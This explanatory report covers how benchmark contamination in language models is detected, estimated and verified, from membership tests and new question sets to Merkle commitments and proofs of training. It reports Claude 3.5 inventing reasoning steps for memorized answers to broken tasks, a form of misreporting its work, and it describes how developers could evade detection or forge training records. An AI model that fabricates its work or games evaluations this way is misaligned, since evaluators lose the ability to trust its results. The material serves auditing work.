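If a test flags a model only when the canary ranks in the lowest 1%, its false-positive rate is at most 1%. This holds only if the canary is random and nobody has a reason to discuss it elsewhere. The order test relies on the same reasoning but uses a random order of questions instead of a random number.

The second is a watermark, in which the creator uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favors words from one of them when writing the text. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, which a statistical test can detect. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that this works when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. A benchmark would be a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus, so watermarks seem better suited to finding leaks in post-training data.

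The third is verbatim extraction, in which the model reproduces a long passage from a short prompt. The false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts the auditor tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If the prompt is "1 2 3 4", the continuation "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because hardly anything else would fit. An unusual 50-token passage has so many plausible alternatives that a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. This is why it was such good evidence when Gemini reproduced a SWE-bench fix from only a task ID.

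However, extraction misses a lot. Lau and colleagues gave open models 50 tokens of a document and compared the next 50 tokens the models generated with the original. The average AUC for separating seen from unseen datasets was only 0.73.

### How three tests did on 25 models

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three tests under conditions closer to a real audit. They used benchmark-sized datasets and models with up to 27 billion parameters, most of them post-trained. When they knew what a model had trained on, the tests were correct 201 times out of 335, or 60%.

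| Test | Correct answers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | Flags unseen data that differ from the reference set, and misses many small datasets |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | Needs far more text than a benchmark contains |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Gives similar scores to seen and unseen parts of the same dataset |

The 60% is lower than the score from always answering "not trained on", which would have been right about 220 times because the model had not trained on the data in about two-thirds of the cases. The researchers used default settings throughout, so better tuning might improve the results. They also didn't count CoDeC's inconclusive scores as correct.

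#### LLM Dataset Inference

With a good reference set, LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases on seen and unseen portions of the Pile, using 2,000 documents from each source. It missed only the Common Crawl text, for all four sizes of Pythia model.

Zarzecki and colleagues then tested three sizes of OLMo 2, which had trained on GSM8K's training questions but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. They used each benchmark's test questions as its reference set. The method correctly flagged the GSM8K training questions in all three models, but it also wrongly flagged those of MMLU and DROP in all three. The researchers think it was responding to differences in difficulty or style between a benchmark's training and test questions. This is a serious weakness, because a benchmark's own unused questions are the most obvious reference set an auditor could choose.

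It also missed questions that models had trained on. All seven medical models it audited had trained on the training questions of MedQA, an exam-based benchmark, but it detected those questions in none of them. It detected MedMCQA's training questions in only four of the seven.

#### Post-Hoc Dataset Inference

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates a synthetic reference set, so it doesn't need a natural one. A small language model trains on part of the suspect dataset and generates imitations of the rest. One classifier then learns to distinguish real texts from imitations by their wording alone, and a second also uses the audited model's token probabilities. If the second classifier is more accurate, the audited model probably trained on the real texts.

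With only 2,000 documents, the imitations were poor. The wording alone separated them from real text with an AUC of about 0.8 to 0.9, so the probabilities added little information. The method detected just one of the 19 datasets that the models had trained on, and nearly all its correct answers were for datasets they had not trained on. With imitations from a model trained on almost the full Pile sources, the number of correct answers on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, but benchmarks don't contain enough text to train a model this way.

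#### CoDeC

CoDeC flagged every portion of the Pile tested, including those the models had not been trained on. Its creators had found the same with MMLU questions that were not in the training data. For OLMo 2, datasets used in pretraining generally scored highest, followed by those used in post-training, then benchmarks the models had never trained on. The groups' scores overlapped, though, so a single score could not show which group a benchmark belonged to.

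### When a negative result means little

A test that finds nothing may have been too weak to find anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, set out how an auditor could estimate this in advance. They use two quantities:

- The exposed fraction, a, is the share of benchmark items that the model saw in training.
- The detector's efficacy, e, is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of unseen items.

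If a tenth of the items are exposed and e is 0.5, exposure shifts the benchmark's average score by only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations. The average over m items has a random error of about 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift amounts to a × e × √m standard errors. To limit false alarms to 5%, the auditor needs a cutoff 1.645 standard errors above the clean average. To get past that cutoff 80% of the time, the shift must be another 0.841 standard errors larger. The total is 2.486, which gives:

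m ≈ (2.486 / (a × e))²

For a = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the formula gives about 2,470 items. Halving the exposed fraction quadruples that number. The table solves the same formula for the smallest exposed fraction that an audit would detect 80% of the time.

| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None | None | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
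| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

If a benchmark has 500 questions and the efficacy is 0.5, a model trained on 100 of the questions would still pass the audit fairly often.

Many tests have an efficacy below 0.5. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, an efficacy of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64. An AUC of 0.52, typical of what Duan and colleagues found when they matched the dates of seen and unseen items, corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.07. At that efficacy, the audit would need about 1,200 items even if all of them were in the training data, and more than 120,000 if a tenth were.

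The formula also assumes that the auditor knows the exact average score of unseen items. In practice, the auditor estimates it from a reference set, which adds error. With 250 reference items and an efficacy of 0.5, no benchmark would be large enough to reveal 10% exposure reliably.

#### Where the formula fails

Shihab and colleagues checked the formula by randomly splitting collections of 1,400 texts and training small models further on one half. Nine combinations of model and collection passed their checks, which included a text-only classifier like the one Das and colleagues used. In all nine, the formula underestimated how many items were needed. Its estimates of 14 to 72 items should have been enough to detect the exposure 80% of the time, but the actual detection rates ranged from 1% to 74%. The typical estimate was about 60% of the number needed.

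The researchers suspect that the bell-curve approximation breaks down in such small samples, but they did not isolate the cause. Simulating the test on texts known to be in or out of the training data gave much better estimates. The figure of 2,470 items is far larger than the sample sizes at which the formula failed, but nobody checked it directly, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

How well the tests detect a leak also depends on its form. In another experiment, the researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model on four copies of each of up to 200 SQuAD questions and compared it with a model that had the same extra training without them. Exact copies widened the score gap between exposed and unexposed questions by about 1.0 standard deviation, paraphrases by 0.7 and copies with shuffled words by 0.4. Training on the answers alone made no measurable difference. Testing more items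 won't reveal a leak that doesn't affect the score.

An outside auditor of a closed model usually can't estimate e, because that requires two sets of similar items, one known to be in the model's training data and one known not to be. An efficacy measured on a small open model may be badly wrong for a much larger one.

### Developers who try to avoid detection

All of this assumes that contamination was accidental. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) considered a developer who deliberately trains on a benchmark and tries to hide it. In their experiments with small open-weight models, contamination raised benchmark performance by up to 15%, while the detectors they tested did no better than guessing.

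The researchers gave no evidence that any company has evaded detection. They judged from published descriptions of decontamination that most developers were probably honest but negligent. But developers have an obvious motive to raise their scores, and the researchers found evasion easy, so a negative result can't clear a developer suspected for other reasons. CoDeC came later and may be harder to evade because it responds to general familiarity with a dataset, but this is an untested guess.

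### Suspicion, comparison and certification

The evidence supports using these tests to choose which benchmarks to examine more closely. A long recited passage or a low-ranking random canary justifies far more suspicion than a high Min-K% score on one question. A positive result from LLM Dataset Inference falls in between, and its strength depends on the reference set.

Comparing models on the same benchmark is also reasonable, and Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC this way to find outliers. In their audit of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, LLM Dataset Inference flagged every family except Gemma on GSM8K's training questions, and Gemma's CoDeC scores were consistently lower. They infer that Gemma probably did not train on those questions, but both tests miss real exposure often enough that it is safer to conclude only that Gemma shows fewer signs of it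 than the others. The models compared should also be of similar size, because CoDeC scores fell as OLMo 2 models got larger.

None of the tests can certify that a score is clean. Shihab and colleagues tried a stricter method that gives a guaranteed minimum for the exposed fraction. At realistic audit sizes, that minimum was always zero, even when they knew that some items were exposed. A developer that cites a negative result should at least report the number of items, the estimated efficacy and the smallest exposed fraction the test could have detected. Auditors need evidence from changes in the score to estimate how many points any exposure added.

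## What do new, altered and private test questions reveal?

A model that has memorized the answers to a test should do worse on new questions of the same difficulty. An auditor can therefore write new questions and compare the scores, without seeing the training data or any token probabilities. Suppose a model scores 92% on the published bakery benchmark and 80% on a new set in the same style. The 12-point gap can have three sources:

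gap = inflation + difference in difficulty + chance

If a model scores 12 points lower on new questions than on old ones, but a model that had seen neither set would also score 5 points lower, exposure probably accounts for about 7 of the 12 points. The auditor therefore has to show that the two sets are equally hard, or measure how much they differ. The gap also leaves out any benefit of exposure that carries over to new questions, which happened when researchers fine-tuned models on half of MuSR.

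### GSM1k, a second version of GSM8K

The model for this kind of study is Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had people write a new set of problems called GSM1k, without help from any language model. They matched it to GSM8K in three steps:

1. They estimated how many steps each GSM8K problem takes and asked for the same mix, showing the writers three GSM8K examples of the right length.
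2. Other workers solved each new problem without seeing the answer. If the two answers differed, the researchers discarded the problem. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived, and a quality audit left 1,375.
3. They dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, since models find bigger numbers harder. This left 1,205.

Three checks compared GSM1k with GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two old models whose training data predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because they can solve very few of the problems.

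The worst models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, which is more convincing than a single large gap. At 70% accuracy, the difference between two sets of this size has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't easily explain 8 points but could explain 2 or 3. (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites a drop of 13% from the same study, but the study itself gives 8%.)

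The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no gap. Their developers may have filtered their data better, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that exposure to the test questions hardly mattered. Zhang, Da and colleagues favor the explanation that the models were good enough, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. Even models with a gap could often solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

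The researchers tested whether memorization caused the gaps by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.03). The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would mean a correlation of 0.6, but the paper's other statistics fit a correlation of 0.36 better.

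The probability a model assigns to GSM8K is only loosely linked to the size of its gap. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models but similar gaps. The Llemma models had high probabilities and almost no gap, although their public training data contain a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd had a large gap but a fairly low probability, and the researchers suspect that a reward model used in its training had passed on GSM8K-style reasoning. A gap can therefore arise without direct exposure, for example if a developer collects training data that resemble the benchmark or chooses between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

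GSM1k is of little use for assessing current models. By mid-2024 the best models already scored over 95% on GSM8K, which leaves almost no room for a gap between the two tests. GSM1k's creators also promised to publish it by June 2025, and once a test is public, later models can train on it.

### ConStat and the expected score

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, point out that slight differences between GSM8K and GSM1k might explain part of the gaps. Their method doesn't require two equally hard tests, because it uses other models to correct for difficulty. The auditor:

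1. tests a group of reference models on the original benchmark and on a similar reference benchmark
2. pairs the scores by rank, the best on one benchmark with the best on the other and so on down, and fits a smooth curve through the pairs
3. tests the suspect model on the reference benchmark and reads its expected score on the original from the curve
4. subtracts this expected score from the actual one to get δ.

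In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. For that score, the curve gives an expected score of 37% on the original benchmark. The model actually scores 72%, so δ, the difference, is 35 points. Repeating the calculation with random samples of the models and questions gives a p-value.

What a large δ means depends on the reference benchmark:

| Reference benchmark | Example for the bakery benchmark | What a large δ suggests |
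|---|---|---|
| The same questions, reworded | "Rolls come six to a bag..." | The model memorized the wording |
| New questions of the same type | A gardener's tulips | The model learned these particular questions |
| Another test of the same skill | A different arithmetic benchmark | The model does unusually well on this benchmark |

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as this excess, whatever caused it. Their definition is closer to what other researchers would call score inflation, and it can include a model that never saw the test if its developer chose the version that scored best. It also makes their method, ConStat, hard to evade. Training on paraphrases can hide exposure from detection methods based on token probabilities, but evading ConStat would also require the model to improve on the reference questions.

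Researchers tested ConStat by fine-tuning small models on benchmark questions or paraphrases of them. Using new questions as the reference, ConStat detected 98% of 61 such models. The best other method detected 71%, even though the researchers had tuned its cutoff on questions they knew to be unseen. ConStat's estimates of score inflation closely tracked the actual score differences between exposed and unexposed questions (r² = 0.94).

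ConStat then examined models from 2024. Mistral 7B scored 39% on GSM8K, about 8 points more than expected from its results on new questions. GSM1k had also found inflated GSM8K scores for Mistral's models, so two different sets of new questions support the finding. The two studies disagree about Phi-2, whose GSM8K score ConStat found was not significantly higher than expected from new questions. The score was 39 points higher than expected from Phi-2's results on MathQA, another arithmetic test, but the researchers attribute this mostly to format. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their MathQA test required a single-token answer.

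ConStat measures inflation only relative to other models, so if all the reference models have benefited equally from the same leak, δ will be close to zero. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions, so they may be easier for it than for other models.

### Questions newer than the model

An auditor can avoid commissioning a matching set by comparing a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff. An early example compared GPT-4's results on old and new Codeforces problems, but it is too small to measure reliably how much contamination inflated the score. GPT-4 solved all 10 older problems, which is consistent with any true success rate above about 74% at the 5% significance level, so it may not have memorized all of them.

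Zhang, Klyman and colleagues give another example from Transluce, an AI research lab, which found that Claude 3.5 "solved" broken versions of Capture the Flag tasks, in which a model has to find a secret string in an insecure computer system. The model had memorized the answers and made up the steps that led to them. This is stronger evidence than a drop in scores because the broken tasks had no legitimate solution.

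Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, regularly add new questions so that part of the test is always recent. Others, such as AntiLeakBench, automatically build questions from facts that changed after a model's cutoff (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*). A benchmark can also be a program that fills in new numbers in its problems each time the test is run. Zhang, Da and colleagues note that such programs produce only variants of the same problems, so a model that had memorized the method would still have an advantage.

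Refreshing a test makes scores harder to compare over time. If one model scored 70% on last year's edition and another scores 72% on this year's, the second model may be better or the new questions may be easier. Running the old model on the new edition would settle this, but it costs more and may be impossible if the company has withdrawn the model. Correcting errors causes the same problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the research group fixed 135 of the 350 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark and removed 12, so scores from before and after the changes are not comparable.

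Epoch AI's newest benchmark, introduced in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), contains 68 problems that were unsolved when it was released. They come from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Since the solutions did not exist, they could not have been in the training data.

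That protection is already weakening. Epoch AI reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by late October 2026. All the models it had tested have published knowledge cutoffs of June or earlier, before any of the problems were solved, but the next generation of models may train on the solutions. A model with web search could also look them up.

### Who holds the private questions?

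Keeping a test private makes it much less likely that a web crawler will copy it, but readers must then trust whoever holds it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues note that unless the holder shares the test with a trustworthy third party, everyone depends on one organization's judgment of whether the test is valid. A company's internal benchmark requires the most trust, because the company writes the questions, runs the test and benefits from a good result.

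An independent holder of private questions still has to get them to the model. Scale AI had to send GSM1k through other companies' APIs. It judged that those companies don't usually train on data sent this way, but held back a few extra problems in case they did. A developer could instead hand over its model's weights, but companies with closed models rarely want to. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* describes TRUCE, a system that can bring the model and the questions together in a secure computing environment. Arrangements like this limit how often people can run a test, and the cost puts small open-source developers at a disadvantage.

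#### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that it keeps mostly private. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. According to a critical LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, four earlier versions of Epoch's paper had not mentioned this support and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

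Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed most of the complaint. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and Epoch's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. OpenAI had all the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch would withhold. That set was unfinished, so Epoch could not yet use it to check the o3 score. Epoch also acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that Epoch "should have pushed harder" to be open about the partnership, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

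Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. In the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development at all, and had downloaded them only long after finalizing the training data.

Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. The arrangement was still weak, because at the time outsiders had only OpenAI's word that it had not. A developer with access to the problems could also gain an advantage without training on them, by collecting similar data or choosing the version of a model that solves the most problems.

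#### The held-out problems

Epoch AI can now compare OpenAI's results on problems the company has with its results on problems it doesn't. In early 2026, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, along with their solutions. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

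| Model | Solved, of the 28 problems OpenAI has | Solved, of the 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three models did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have, the opposite of what exposure would produce. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed no evidence of overfitting. But the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide some inflated scores on the rest. Epoch could check this by comparing scores on the same two groups of problems for models from Google or Anthropic, which have neither group. The counts may also be slightly wrong, because Epoch later corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7.

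On the easier Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 problems but only 237 of the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. Epoch AI reports that this difference is not statistically significant. But with so few problems in the second group, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so 10 points of score inflation would usually not show up as significant.

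Published work can make a private problem easier than intended. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer that can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result can raise its score without seeing the questions in advance. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examines Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Users write their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, so there is no fixed test to leak. The leaderboard turns the votes into points. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and an 11-point lead about 52%.

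The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10. Arena did not require companies to publish every result, so they could publish only their highest scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard.

Selecting the best-scoring variant raises the score even if all the variants are equally good, because every score contains some random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 identical models will on average score about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

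Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this. It says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer can submit several variants if there is capacity, and that large companies test more models because they build more. It also notes, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from this kind of random error.

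The main dispute is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues write in one place that testing 10 variants raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Arena objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose. It estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks as new votes come in. It argues that any larger gain must come from finding a better model, which is the purpose of a benchmark.

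Arena's estimate is more plausible for the part due to chance. But a variant can also be better at winning votes on Arena without being better at other work. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they saw limited benefits on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to votes by people. Companies also receive users' prompts through their APIs whenever their models appear on Arena, so testing more variants gives them more of this data.

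If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark the model's score as "provisional" until it had received 2,000 votes after the model's release. This would reduce the effect of chance, but readers would still not see the losing variants' scores.

### Questions that models can answer but not learn

In May 2026, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposed publishing benchmarks in a form that is useless for training. It defines a benchmark as contamination-resistant if a model can still answer the published version, but training on that version does not improve the model's general performance. It also requires that the original text be impractical to recover, that a model give about the same answers as it would to the plain questions, and that the test work for different models.

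As a language model processes a question, it stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at each of its layers. It needs those numbers, but not the original words, to write an answer. Ordinary training does require the words, because the model learns by predicting each one from those before it. Under the proposal, the benchmark's creators would therefore run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the stored numbers, one further set of numbers for the last token, and the answer in plain text. A crawler that copied the file about Nadia's rolls would get the numbers and the answer, "27", but not the wording of the question.

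Other models store different numbers, so evaluators would need to translate the anchor model's numbers for each model they test. If a model did badly, a poor translation might be the cause. The proposal cites evidence that different models develop similar internal representations, but it includes no experiment on an actual benchmark.

The files would also be large. For Llama 2 7B, the numbers for 100,000 tokens, enough for 1,000 short questions, take up about 50 gigabytes, which compression might reduce to 350 megabytes. The same questions as plain text would be less than one megabyte.

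A more serious problem is that readers would have to trust questions they could not inspect. OpenAI read SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, ran their tests, and found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Outsiders could not do the same with a benchmark of this kind. The proposal suggests publishing some sample questions and checking that models score about the same on the plain and converted versions.

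The protection would probably work better against accidental copying than against cheating. Researchers have recovered text from stored keys and values in models with an older design. A developer who wanted to cheat might not need such an attack, since a model that can answer a question from its stored keys and values might also repeat the question if asked. The developer could also train a model to produce the published answers directly from the keys and values.

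The method suits single questions with fixed answers. It works poorly for tests of agents, where each action changes what the model sees next. These are now among the most important tests of leading models. The method would also be hard to use on closed models such as Claude or GPT, because someone has to load the numbers into the model itself, and normally only the developer could do that.

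## Can a developer prove what it trained on without publishing the data?

Suppose a company claims that its secret corpus did not include the bakery benchmark. To confirm this independently, a verifier has to establish that the company hasn't edited its records since training, that the records cover everything the model trained on, and that the benchmark isn't in them. Cryptography makes the first easy to show, but it is much harder to show that the records are complete.

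### Committing to the data before the test exists

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code. A developer that publishes a hash of its training data has therefore committed to those data.

A Merkle tree lets the developer reveal one part of the data without revealing the rest. Suppose there are four batches of training text, in the order the model saw them, with hashes 14, 52, 38 and 91. As a toy rule for combining two hashes, multiply the left one by 7 and the right one by 3, add the results, and keep the last two digits:

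- 14 and 52 give 254, so their combined hash is 54.
- 38 and 91 give 539, so their combined hash is 39.
- 54 and 39 give 495, so the hash of the whole tree, called the root, is 95.

The developer publishes only the root, 95. If an auditor later asks for the third batch, the developer hands it over along with 91 and 54. The auditor hashes the batch to get 38, combines it with 91 to get 39, then combines 54 with 39 to get 95, which matches the published root. If the developer had secretly deleted Nadia's question from the batch, changing its hash to 45, the root would have been 42. Swapping the first two batches would have given 59, so the root also fixes the order of training.

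With only 100 possible values, a cheat could easily find another batch that gives the right root. Real hash functions commonly have about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which makes this practically impossible. To prove that one document is among 10 billion in the tree, the developer needs to supply only 34 other hashes. The developer should mix a secret random number into each document before hashing, or a rival could guess a document and check the guess against a revealed hash.

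The date of the commitment matters most. If the developer published the root in June and someone wrote the bakery questions from scratch in August, the committed data cannot contain them, so the auditor doesn't need to search it. For an older benchmark, the auditor has to search, and a random sample is not enough. If only one of 10 billion pages contains the test questions, a sample of a million pages has a 0.01% chance of including it.

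The root also doesn't show that the developer trained on the committed data, or only on that data. A developer could commit to a clean corpus and train on a different one.

### Checking a training transcript

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to test whether a record of training is genuine. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. Shavit (2023) had already pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that rerunning the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier needs checks that take less.

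Before training, the developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash as a random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the data would change the entire order. This stops a developer from choosing initial weights close to a finished model's, or from writing fake data that push the weights toward a chosen result.

After training, the verifier:

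1. recomputes the seed from the data and checks the initial weights
2. tests whether each checkpoint has memorized the data that supposedly came just before it
3. looks for sudden jumps in the weights or in the loss on held-out text
4. retrains the suspicious segments and a few random ones, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the reported ones.

The memorization test relies on a model's tendency to overfit briefly to whatever it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this for a text d and a checkpoint W as:

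M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

On average, M is highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trains on d, then declines. The verifier can also use the change in M between consecutive checkpoints to estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped, because skipped texts should show changes similar to those of held-out texts. Suppose the change is below a chosen cutoff for 10% of held-out texts and 2% of declared texts. If the developer had skipped a share κ of the declared texts, at least κ × 10% of the declared texts should be below the cutoff, so κ is at most about 20%.

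Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of cheating on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens.

| Attack | What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one training run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier data |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints between two real ones to hide the jump | The invented checkpoints have not memorized the right data |
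| Subtraction | Skips some of the declared data | The memorization test, even when only 5% is missing |
| Addition | Trains on undeclared data as well | A larger change in the weights, confirmed by retraining |

The memorization and seed checks, using 1% of the data, cost about 1.3% as much as training. Retraining is extra.

Adding undeclared data is the attack that matters most for contamination, and this method handles it worst. The memorization test can't detect it because the verifier doesn't know which undeclared texts to try. In the experiment, the researchers added at least 5% extra data to one segment, or roughly 25 million tokens. A benchmark with 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each is about 250 times smaller. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, the stage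 at which the ZebraLogic puzzles got into Olmo 3's training.

The method doesn't rely on the developer's honesty, but the verifier has to see the data, weights and code, so the developer must trust the verifier to keep them confidential.

### Forged records

A developer might instead keep the real checkpoints and change the data in the training record. It could replace a batch that contained a test question with a clean batch that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes using such a forgery to deny having trained on a particular example.

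A forged batch never reproduces the weights exactly, but honest retraining doesn't always do so either, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the two kinds of error on models with up to 5.7 million parameters. When they replaced whole batches, the error from forgery was at least 10,000 times the error from honest retraining at two common levels of numerical precision, and 100 times at a third, bfloat16, so a careful verifier would easily notice the forgery.

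Replacing a single example was harder to detect. With batches of 100 in bfloat16, the forgery error was sometimes about as large as the noise. This is worrying for contamination audits because a developer could hide a test question by changing one example, and developers commonly train large models in bfloat16. However, existing forgeries were inconsistent, and a developer would have to hide every occurrence of the question. Choi and colleagues propose deriving the seed from the data, which should also block these forgeries because the changed dataset would require a different order.

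Setting the limit for acceptable error is also difficult. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier that sets the limit from the noise on its own GPU. This verifier could reject an honest record from a different type of GPU, because the error between the two types can be 100 times larger than that noise.

### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records training as it happens instead of testing a transcript afterward. At every update, it stores a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after. It signs these entries and links them in a chain, then replays a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data produced the new weights. A verifier can later ask whether a particular text was in the training data. With the software running, training a model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long.

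The system detected undeclared data with near certainty at the amounts known to let an attacker corrupt a model, when the researchers spread the data evenly through training. A small leak is harder to catch. If each update has a probability p of being replayed and k updates include undeclared data, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, this probability is 95% for 300 updates but only 1% for one. A single update in the GPT-2 experiment used about 490,000 tokens, almost five times the length of the bakery benchmark. Replaying more updates would increase the probability but require more computation.

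Liu and Sharma also have to assume that the developer can't tamper with the recording software, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. They protect the software by making it very hard to read or alter. This is a weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof, and a large company would have the skill and motive to attack the software.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a proof of training as one in which a developer proves that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the dataset.

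The developer writes the training calculation as a huge set of equations, commits to every intermediate value, and answers random challenges about them. One common technique, sumcheck, verifies a sum of a billion terms in 30 short rounds. A developer who had changed any of the values would almost certainly fail the challenges. If the proof covered all of training from random initial weights, it would rule out undeclared data, which sampling can't do. The developer would still need to prove that the committed data don't contain the benchmark.

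The proofs are very slow to produce, although checking them is fast. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. For language models, *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers only LoRA fine-tuning, in which the main model stays fixed and a small add-on is trained. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes a step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about four weeks. The proofs also cover a whole-number version of the calculation, which isn't exactly what the GPUs computed.

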